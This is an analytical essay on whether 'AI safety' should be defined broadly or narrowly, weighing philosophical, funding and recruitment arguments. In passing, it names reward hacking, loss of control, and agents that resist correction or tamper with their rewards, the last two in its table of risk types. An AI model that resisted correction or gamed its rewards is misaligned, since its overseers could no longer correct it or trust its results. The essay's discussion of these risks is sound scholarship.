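# Should "AI Safety" Be Defined Broadly or Narrowly? The Strategic Arguments

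## What does it mean to define AI safety broadly or narrowly?

"AI safety" is the usual name for work that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. People in the field disagree about which harms the name should cover. A broad definition covers all or most of them, including biased decisions about loans and jobs, loss of privacy and damage to users' mental health. A narrow definition covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass death, and existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Survivors can rebuild after a catastrophe, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines an existential disaster as one from which humanity cannot recover. No authority can settle what "AI safety" means, and people argue over it because the definition affects who joins the field, who funds it, whom governments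 consult and what companies can take credit for.

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, collected the main positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Yudkowsky said these are different risks and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with existential risk, saw little need for an umbrella term and said people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed that anyone had widened the term. According to Nelson, academic researchers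 scoped the field first, followed by companies' trust and safety teams, which handle abuse, harmful content and user protection. Nelson said their definition was always broad and others were now trying to narrow it.

Nelson's example of shrinking was the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the British government had announced the previous autumn. The example only partly fits, because the government narrowed the range of systems but not the range of harms. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives a working definition of AI safety that covers harms "deliberate or accidental", to anyone from a single person to the whole world, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. The institute's early testing priorities included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as loss of control. But it was to concentrate on the most advanced AI, and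 to look at single-purpose systems only where the potential for harm was high.

Yudkowsky told Semafor that most people in the field of AI bias scorn extinction risk, and that they were probably broadening every word for work on preventing extinction in order to kill that work. Yudkowsky called this a guess, and Albergotti reports no evidence for it. Nelson tells a similar story with the roles reversed, so each side believes that it had the word first and that the other side is changing its meaning.

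### Three definitions and four cases

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) names three definitions of the field. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever the kind or size of those harms. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. The Safety Conception is the broad definition and the Catastrophic Conception is the narrow one. The Engineering Conception is neither, because it classifies projects by their method rather than by the type of harm they address.

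Four cases illustrate how the definitions differ. The last involves loss of control, which means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer effectively constrain what it does.

| Case | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | In | Out | In: an audit of the tool. Out: a philosophical paper on what fairness requires |
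| A chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression | In | Out | In: a hazard analysis before release. Out: a proposal for a legal age limit |
| Help with a bioweapon | In | In | In: stress tests of the model's safeguards. Out: a licensing rule for large models |
| Loss of control of an AI system | In | In | In: experiments on badly specified goals. Out: a theoretical argument that capable agents tend to seek power |

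The Catastrophic Conception is harder to apply in practice than its column suggests. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, which count as catastrophe research only if we assume that their lessons will carry over to future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments, with only one presenting its contribution in terms of future systems. An author who makes that assumption will usually already accept the narrow definition.

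The bioweapon case raises a different problem. Habli and McDermid (2024) explain in *AI Safety* that traditional safety management deals with accidents and leaves deliberate harm to the separate discipline of security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) keeps that division by defining safety only in terms of unintended harm. But a terrorist who gets a chatbot's help intends the harm, so a traditional safety engineer could regard one of the two central cases of the narrow definition as a security problem. Habli and McDermid think the boundary is breaking down. In their example, a malicious person puts small stickers on a stop sign, and a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) instead distinguishes the two by whether they have a stopping point. Safety has one, which is the level of remaining risk that a society will tolerate, whereas security against an opponent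 who adapts does not. By that test, much of what is called safety in AI developers' safety frameworks and the laws based on them is security.

The Safety Conception is the broadest of the three definitions, but it still excludes much of what universities teach as AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, explanations that we owe people for their own sake, justice for those whom a system has already harmed, and work on how AI might help people flourish. None of these is mainly about preventing harm. The definition does include research on social harms (discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and economic injury), the traditional subject of AI ethics.

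Many researchers state one definition of AI safety but use another in their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use two terms from philosophy to distinguish the manifest concept, which people think they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines what they include. Their evidence includes Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, which opened with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences but then said the field was "particularly concerned with existential risks". They think the Safety Conception should also guide practice, because they believe it would reduce harm the most.

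Some definitions fall between the extremes. Habli and McDermid applied five scopes to six hypothetical systems. Under the traditional scope, only a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign raises a safety problem. A slightly wider scope adds a health-screening system that works less well for patients with dark skin, because the unfairness leads to bodily harm. The third scope adds direct causes of such harm, such as a system that weakens trust in doctors' judgement. The fourth, which they prefer, adds indirect causes, such as fake news that erodes confidence in independent regulators, and possibly racially biased sentencing. Only the widest scope clearly covers all six systems, but they fear it would overwhelm safety engineers' current methods. A biased hiring tool would be hard to include under any of the intermediate scopes, because the harm it does is economic and only distantly linked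 to anyone's health.

### Concept creep and the choice of baseline

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the phrase "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept can creep vertically, to include milder cases, or horizontally, to include new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" to mean intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Since then, the word has expanded vertically to include acts that were not intended or repeated, and horizontally to include adults in offices and messages online.

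Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has expanded in the same way in AI. They measure this change against the definition used in safety science, which engineers rely on in industries such as transport and energy. In that field, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) similarly defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The scope of this definition depends on what counts as "unacceptable" and "harm". Traditionally, harm means damage to human health, property or the environment, and damage to health means bodily injury or severe psychological injury such as trauma. Safety science is a reasonable baseline because many writers already treat AI safety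 as an extension of it, international standards for electronic and automotive systems use its definition, and its practitioners broadly agree on what safety means.

Against that baseline, bias in hiring is horizontal creep because it is a systemic injustice, a kind of harm that safety engineers had treated as peripheral or ignored. A chatbot that leaves its user anxious or depressed is vertical creep, because the harm is still to health but falls below the old threshold. A suicide would have counted from the start, but attention to moods, loneliness and dependence is new. Fearnley and Habli class loss of control to a superintelligent system as horizontal creep, alongside hiring bias. They do not classify bioweapons. Mass death from disease is a traditional harm to health, and the only part of the case that might be new to safety engineering is the presence of an attacker.

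Many advocates of the narrow definition would be surprised to see existential risk listed as an expansion, and the classification is debatable. Fearnley and Habli justify it by arguing that existential risk also includes non-physical harms, such as the erosion of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. This reasoning fits permanent disempowerment, but it fits extinction less well, because extinction consists of deaths, which engineers have always put at the top of their list of harms. Extinction caused by AI is new more in its scale and mechanism (a machine pursuing its own goals) than in the kind of harm.

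Even with that reservation, the analysis changes how one should interpret the complaint that breadth dilutes the term, because the disputants disagree about what it originally meant. For Yudkowsky, it meant preventing extinction, and bias was added later. A traditional safety engineer would regard both as additions. For Nelson, the term originally covered everything and was narrowed later. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues for narrowing it in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky, to the harms that AI does now, above all to already marginalised communities. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress or regress. They attribute it primarily to the technology, since a system that converses with millions of people can do kinds of damage that a signalling system cannot. They also note that political actors sometimes stretch a concept on purpose to make a problem sound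 more serious.

### A short history of the term

Concern about AI catastrophe is older than the name "AI safety". According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about machines more intelligent than humans as an existential risk, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into a technical agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger, a member of the community concerned with these risks, recalls that it adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. Krueger sees this as a bid for legitimacy, because the phrase also covered respectable problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The bid worked well enough that some members later promoted the term "AI existential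 safety" to counter the dilution. Others adopted "AI alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its makers or of humanity. Albergotti writes that people who studied algorithmic bias and surveillance saw themselves until recently as working in separate fields, but that after ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, "AI safety" became an umbrella term for nearly every drawback of automation. Around the time of Britain's international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice-President Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes were not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with them. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned its focus to national security and crime.

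If Krueger's recollection is right, the people most worried about extinction were the first to broaden the term, for strategic reasons, and some of them regretted it. That would undermine both accounts in Semafor. This is one insider's memory, but the content of the 2016 paper supports it. The paper covers accidents that arise from the poor design of real-world systems, a description that fits a household robot as well as a superintelligence.

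Researchers in 2026 still use both broad and narrow definitions. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Silva disapproves of the narrow definition but used it for the count because it determines which risks the leading developers must act on under their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks centre on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, though Silva notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's also cover discrimination. By this count, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by which time it had passed that of ethics research, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Another team had sorted papers from overlapping conferences and found a larger safety category because it included robustness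 and explainability. Silva concludes that the scope of safety is a "definitional choice", and any figure for the size of the field depends on that choice.

Official documents lean the other way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its agenda ranges from pandemic-scale weapons and loss of control to sexual abuse images and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, but discrimination is not one of its seven policy areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has sections on labour markets and human autonomy but no separate section on bias. In these two documents, at least, the broad definition gives more attention to psychological harm than to discrimination.

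### The word, the alliance and the demand

People arguing over breadth often conflate three things that can vary separately: how much the word "safety" covers, how wide a range of people work together, and how much they ask of governments or companies. Someone who uses "safety" only for extinction risk may demand a halt to all development of more powerful models, while someone who uses it for every harm may ask only that companies report incidents.

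Two American policy documents, compared by Wang (2024) in *Contesting AI Safety*, use "safety" in very different senses. In the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, it means preventing unintended harm, including discrimination, when people use a system in the ordinary way. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was drafted with mass casualties and very large financial losses in mind. A model could satisfy the bill but fail the Blueprint, or follow the Blueprint and still cause a disaster. Yet supporters of both could speak to each other about "AI safety". Wang calls the term a boundary object, meaning that it lets different communities cooperate on a loose common understanding without a precise definition. A 2023 presidential executive order used the term for issues as different as civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity.

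*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies in a debate that many people see as a clash of two sides. These groups can form alliances in different ways. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "conflationary alliance" for one held together by a word that its members understand differently. Groups can instead unite around a shared demand, a specific policy that they support for different reasons, without agreeing on a definition of "safety". For example, a civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity researcher might both oppose preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same subject, because each has a state law to protect.

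The distinction clarifies the best-known argument in the Semafor article. Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. No agency has the capacity for all that. This is an argument against giving one institution every task, but several offices with separate tasks might still share a name, a budget line or a coalition. Yudkowsky's remark about fair loans, by contrast, is about the word itself, since people who use one name for two problems may come to think of them as one.

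Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition because they expect it to reduce more harm, as funders and governments would judge each project on its merits, and to bring in researchers with social as well as technical expertise. Other supporters hope that a common term will hold together a larger political alliance that could also win the policies that matter most for preventing catastrophe. According to Krueger, the aim of a broad definition in 2015 was legitimacy, and this is still the aim of those who think that attention to present harms makes warnings about future ones more credible. Fearnley and Habli add a practical benefit. If "safety" can refer to many harms, a developer writing a safety case has to state which ones it covers. A safety case, used in industries such as rail and energy, is a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in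 a given setting.

Nearly all the claimed drawbacks of a broad definition correspond to its claimed gains. Money and attention may drift from catastrophe to problems that are easier to study or more popular. The term may also cause disputes within the field and outside it, where opponents can dismiss all AI safety work as "woke AI". John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A broad term may also make it easier to present something as safety progress when it is not, such as a general gain in a model's capability, a practice known as safetywashing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the same accusation against the narrow definition, because a company that talks only about distant catastrophes can sound responsible while resisting rules about its present products.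 Finally, a minister who hears that AI has become safer may not learn whether chatbots have become politer or whether someone is less likely to build a bioweapon.

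## Which definition would best reduce harm?

One way to choose between the definitions is to ask how each would affect a research field that adopted it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do this in their *Philosophical Studies* paper defending the broad definition. They use conceptual engineering, in which philosophers evaluate concepts as tools and try to improve them. Their version is common in feminist philosophy, where writers have redesigned concepts such as gender with emancipation in mind. Philosophers using it first state the purposes a concept should serve, then revise the concept to serve them better.

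In their view, the concept of AI safety should both explain why the central research programmes in AI safety belong to a single field and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They think a definition helps or hurts people only indirectly, through decisions about which research gets priority and which experts have a say in policy.

### The argument for a broad field

The first purpose is hard to meet because safety research is so varied. Some philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, while engineers build tools that detect when a system receives inputs it was not designed for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the aim of preventing harm from AI unites such projects. The narrow definition would exclude much standard work, because methods for making models robust or examining their internal workings apply to small harms as much as to large ones.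 The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophers' work, and a definition broader than harm prevention would include unrelated projects.

But a common aim is a fairly weak connection. Brake designers, traffic police and chemists who study exhaust fumes all try to reduce the harm that cars do, yet few people would group them into a single discipline. Even if the first test shows that the broad definition describes existing research better, it does not follow that anyone should organise research that way.

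For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that follows each definition in turn. Their comparison of the broad and narrow definitions runs roughly as follows:

1. A field's definition affects how much harm AI does, through the projects that the field prioritises and the experts whom policymakers consult.
2. A field with the broad definition would rank projects only by how much harm each could be expected to prevent, and policymakers would choose experts only for their knowledge of how to prevent harm.
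3. A field with the narrow definition would rank projects by how much catastrophic harm from future systems each could be expected to prevent. Work on other harms would automatically get low priority, and policymakers would leave out the people who knew about those harms.
4. Any way of choosing projects and experts other than the one in step 2 is likely to prevent less harm.
5. The broad definition is therefore likely to reduce harm more.

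The Engineering Conception fails for a similar reason, since it restricts the methods researchers may use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, so Yudkowsky's proposal of two names for two problems would not satisfy them. They want research on both kinds of harm to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

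On its own, step 4 is close to a truism, since people who aim at something other than preventing harm will probably prevent less of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give reasons to expect a narrow field to do worse, the first being that large and small harms share causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Some catastrophes that safety researchers describe, such as a permanent loss of political power after AI has undermined democratic processes, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore expect people who study deceptive AI to learn from research on misinformation.

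This is convincing for harmful content but less so for loss of control. Researchers working on scalable oversight, for example, look for ways to supervise systems that are more capable or knowledgeable than their supervisors. They can test a technique on a task that the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get the model to behave as desired, and the expert judges the result. A supervisor's inability to tell whether an answer is right is a serious problem for controlling advanced AI, but it is not usually why a bank's software discriminates.

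Their next reason is that technical work is easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. A narrow field has to assume that the lessons carry over to future systems. Most people who make that assumption already accept the narrow definition, so the field favours insiders. Research by Shazeda Ahmed gives this some support. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises Ahmed's account of AI safety as a community with its own terminology and source texts and close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The Alignment Forum, a website that the community uses in place of a journal, accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts. But Ahmed also argued that the community's shared outlook had helped it to build a field and spread information quickly.

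### Power and rights

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, had already criticised the field on other grounds. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Governments were also taking an interest, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Lazar and Nelson judged the field's technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they warn that, without checks, people use advanced digital technologies to gain money and power at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They argue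 that making AI safe includes protecting those values.

Their argument makes one claim about methods and another about values, and the claim about methods does not require a broad definition. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch is concerned with human extinction but still argues that no area of technical research, including AI safety, is certain to help humanity, because the outcome depends on where and how people apply the ideas. Stephen Casper, a technical safety researcher, adds that leading AI companies benefit when people see catastrophe as a problem of technical alignment, because the alignment work these companies call necessary could also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. Someone who cared only about extinction could accept both points, keep the narrow definition, and conclude that the field needs more political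 scientists.

The claim about values supports a definition even broader than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, which leaves out much work on power and legitimacy. Their example of such work is an earlier paper by Lazar. One company's software might screen job applicants for most employers in a country, accurately and without bias. Perhaps no applicant would be worse off than before, but people could still ask what gives the company the right to so much power over them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers that complaint only if having no say counts as a harm.

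Some critics who care about current harms are wary of treating them as safety issues at all. In a speech around the time of the 2023 summit, Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023) noted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that many people applauded her mention of current harms, but that she still tied policymaking firmly to "safe AI".

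Technical safety research also contains an argument for taking more people's interests into account. Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented it at the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, drawing on joint work with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world, but a system maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Zhuang proved that, under mild assumptions, enough optimisation leads to states that are arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system sacrifices the omitted features to increase the included ones.

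The mathematics is the same if each feature matters to a different person, and the people whose concerns the system ignores then end up worse off. Some of the audience replied that the conclusion might not follow if the features were not independent, since improving one could then improve another. Even where the result holds, it is about the objectives we give to AI systems. Valenzuela and Harding treat it as a reason to broaden the AI safety community, but that requires also assuming that a community will overlook interests that nobody in it represents.

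### Do real fields choose on merit?

People who fear catastrophe will worry that the broad field Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose would give catastrophic risk a lower priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the field would only stop giving it priority automatically. If work on catastrophe prevents more harm than the alternatives, they argue, a broad field will choose it on merit, and if it doesn't, the narrow field has been misdirecting its effort. This is a good answer if fields choose on merit, as step 2 assumes, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence that real fields do.

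Medical research provides a rough test. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, has a mission that covers all of human health. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compares its funding for 46 diseases with the burden of each, measured in disability-adjusted life-years, which count both early death and years lived in poor health. Burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, whereas funding in 2008 explained 88%. Burden had no statistically significant association with 2019 funding after controlling for past funding. Changes in burden also made little difference. Drug use disorders' share of the national burden rose by 58% between 2008 and 2019, but their funding rose by only 25%. Dementia's share rose by 4% and its funding by 352%.

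Other studies disagree about how weak the connection is. *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found that, with HIV excluded as an outlier, none of five measures of burden explained more than about 5% of the variation in funding in 2019. Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages, while Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme values. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* reports 31% for 2017, very close to Ballreich and colleagues' figure, but interprets it as a sign of proportionate allocation.

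A disease's burden is also an imperfect guide to how much research funding it merits, because a terrible disease may offer scientists few promising leads. Ballreich and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt that the diseases with the most promising leads in 2019 were so nearly the same as those a decade or two earlier. They suspect that researchers and officials who have built careers around a disease defend its funding, and that patients' groups lobby for their own causes. According to Carter and Gevorkian, the increase in dementia funding was a deliberate political decision, and some researchers responded by adding references to Alzheimer's disease to grants that had little to do with it.

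Expert reviewers cannot reliably correct all this by picking the best projects. *Why do reviewers disagree?* cites a literature review that found peer review predicts research outcomes weakly at best. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes two analyses of about 130,000 NIH grants. The first found that grants with better review scores produced more citations and patents. The second found that the scores were informative only for the top 2% of proposals. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where the funding cut-off usually falls, they predicted success hardly better than a coin toss.

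Harding and Kirk-Giannini's remarks about assessment imply that the problem is worse for AI safety. If results on existing systems are easier to assess, reviewers in a broad field can verify the benefits of a fairer lending model more easily than those of a method for controlling a system that nobody has built. A cautious reviewer would favour the lending project even if the expected benefits were equal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use this premise to criticise the narrow definition, but it also gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to doubt that judging projects on merit will protect their work.

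The comparison also treats the two fields unequally. Both are ideal as first described, since the narrow one ranks projects by how much catastrophic harm they can be expected to prevent. An ideal narrow field would not favour insiders. It would support an experiment on a present-day model that was likely to help prevent a catastrophe, even if the experiment's author had never mentioned catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how a real narrow field might go wrong when they object that narrow fields exclude outsiders and let companies resist regulation while talking about safety. They do not ask how a real broad field might go wrong, and the NIH shows some of the ways.

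None of this proves that the narrow definition is better. A narrow field would have the same fallible reviewers and its own entrenched interests, and the Alzheimer's grants show that researchers will relabel their work to fit a protected priority. Funding within a field also tends to follow past spending, so changing the definition may alter less than either side expects. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define AI safety as mitigating the harms that AI systems cause, but the topics they survey include scalable oversight and corrigibility (a system's tendency to accept correction), both long associated with advanced AI. This is only slight evidence, because they selected topics to which philosophers could contribute most.

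### The case for specialisation

Even a field with excellent judgement might do better to divide itself up. Albergotti's comparison with a workplace safety agency was about capacity, and it also applies to professions. Albergotti thinks the people who prevent nuclear disaster or keep criminals from making bioweapons probably should not also check whether image generators reflect ethnic diversity.

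The two jobs require different skills. Testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus requires biologists, secure facilities and a willingness to keep some results secret. Finding out whether a lender's model discriminates requires records of its decisions and knowledge of discrimination law, and publishing the results may be the best way to make the lender change. Fearnley and Habli also see some value in keeping fields distinct, because it helps people decide who should prevent a harm, who should answer for it afterwards and which methods are suitable. If researchers merge safety with other desirable properties, it may be harder to see which tests measure safety and what has to be given up to achieve it.

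Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reasoning also fails to account for specialisation. They compare how much harm the AI safety community would prevent under each definition, but they should compare how much everyone would prevent. If a narrow AI safety field ignored biased lending and an AI ethics field dealt with it well, borrowers would be no worse off under the narrow definition. They could answer that the name brings influence, because governments that want advice about AI consult "AI safety" experts and overlook others. That may be true, but governments could also correct this by consulting both fields.

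The best reply to the case for specialisation is that a broad field can contain specialists. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, and its cancer researchers and psychiatrists can work in separate laboratories. A common organisation can also deal with problems that span several specialties. Fearnley and Habli think that a broader concept of safety encourages more comprehensive risk management, which shows how risks interact and where reducing one means accepting more of another. For example, a company that reads its users' conversations to catch would-be bioweapon makers reduces all its users' privacy. Separate teams for misuse and privacy might each propose a sensible policy without noticing that the two conflict.

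This is a persuasive reply, but it weakens the earlier one about merit. If a broad field has separate institutes with their own budgets, a project on loss of control no longer competes with a project on lending. Work on catastrophe is then protected by its separate budget, and someone has to decide how large that budget should be. At the NIH, the director and the heads of the institutes draw up a preliminary budget, and Congress makes the final decision. A broad field with specialised institutes may well be the most sensible arrangement, but it would differ from the field in step 2, where every project competes on its expected contribution to reducing harm. It would also keep the kind of division that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want companies to end by merging their ethics and safety teams.

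### How much depends on the probability of catastrophe

In their reply about priorities, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in passing that they suspect work on catastrophe will not turn out to have more merit than other work. They do not defend this or estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Their formal argument does not depend on this suspicion, but it affects how much anyone could lose by accepting their proposal.

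Suppose two projects cost the same. The first lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in a million, which saves 1,000 lives on average. The second is almost certain to save 300. The first is better, but if it lowers the chance by only one in ten million, it saves 100 lives on average and the second is better. It is hard to determine by experiment which probability is right, and reviewers who can barely distinguish between ordinary medical grants are unlikely to settle it.

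In this example, the project's value depends on how much it lowers the chance of disaster, not on how high that chance was to begin with. A high chance of catastrophe usually leaves more room for improvement, but someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and that nothing can be done about it has no reason to fund the work. Values also matter, because people who count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm of extinction will see much smaller reductions in risk as a priority than people who count only those alive today.

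Philosophers disagree about where to start when estimating the probability that AI will destroy humanity. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that most discussions assume humanity will survive and then ask how things could go wrong. It discusses an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that instead assumes powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what could save us.

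If funders could judge merit perfectly, these disagreements would hardly affect the choice of definition. A broad field would fund work on catastrophe whenever that was the best use of the money and fund something better when it was not, so it would do at least as well as a narrow field. Because funders make mistakes, the probabilities matter much more. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can accept a broad field that neglects it, since they expect the neglect to do little harm, but someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and that research can prevent it has good reason to want protected funding for that research until there is evidence that a broad field would recognise its value.

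## Does a broad definition bring in more researchers and expertise?

Supporters of a broad definition also hope that it will attract people who would otherwise stay out of AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it from a different angle. The paper reviews published research to show how varied the field already is. It also warns that the public may come to think AI safety is only about extinction, and that people who doubt predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general.

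### What a review of 383 papers can show

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Each paper also had to contain a term linked to a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "operate" or "delete". They finished searching on 1 November 2023 and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, whose motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, or whose results applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

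They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, listed here from the most common to the least.

| Type of risk | Typical problems |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifiers that fail on mislabelled, unusual or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody understands; privacy violations |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices, slow retraining |
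| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals do not match human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that an attacker has altered |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards; malevolent superintelligence |

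The few papers that discuss extinction directly are in the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety work engineers have long done on aircraft and power stations, and that existential risk should not define the field.

The review shows that much published research can reasonably be called AI safety. It is a poor guide to how common each concern is, because the results depend heavily on the search terms and sources. In machine learning, "robust" commonly describes a method that still works when the data are noisy, so searching for it finds many papers about noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not search for "fair" or "bias", and the breadth they found is mostly within engineering, so it gives little support to including discrimination. They also left out most preprints and all discussion on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, another website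 popular with people worried about extinction. They acknowledge these gaps and warn that the review captures the field only as it stood in November 2023.

A bigger problem for the recruitment argument is that everyone in the sample was already doing the work. The number of papers had grown every year since 2016, during roughly the period when Kasirzadeh believes public debate was narrowing towards extinction. An engineer can make a classifier more reliable without ever thinking of it as AI safety, and applying the label later adds a paper to the field without producing any new research. The review also did not measure whether any of this work makes a catastrophe less likely. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh predict that a broader framing would involve more people and could bring in more money, but they do not test either prediction.

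Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, later defended the broad view, arguing that it would improve governance. Laws could target failures that regulators can observe. Specialists in software security, ethics, safety engineering and human-computer interaction would have their expertise recognised, which would make coalitions easier to build. Regulators could borrow flexible oversight methods from medical-device law, and companies would have to meet measurable standards instead of making vague pledges about doomsday. People who never agree on the chance of extinction could still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Of these arguments, only the one about recognition bears on who joins the field. It is plausible, but a funder could also recognise these specialists by paying them to join a project.

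Kasirzadeh also replies to two objections. The first is that fixes for today's systems will not work on a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections developed into strict rules through decades of learning from failures. This is a good answer for accidents that people can study afterward, but it does not cover a first failure that nobody survives. The second objection is that talk of extinction attracts attention and money. Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has some value but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. Whether fear of extinction brings people in is partly an empirical question, and there is now some evidence on it.

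### Why researchers enter or stay away

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found many researchers who worry about AI but not mainly about extinction, as we would expect if the existential framing excludes people. The survey, run in June and July 2024, asked 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias was named by 4.5%, and alignment and control by 4.0%, so extending "safety" to cover bias would still leave out most of these researchers' main worries.

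The survey had a response rate of only 7.6%, and AI has advanced a lot since 2024. It also asked each researcher for a single worry, which hides any others. A researcher who put misinformation first may also fear extinction, and one who put malicious use first may have been thinking of bioweapons, which the narrow definition covers. O'Donovan and colleagues show how many people a broad label might appeal to, but they did not ask whether a label had put anyone off.

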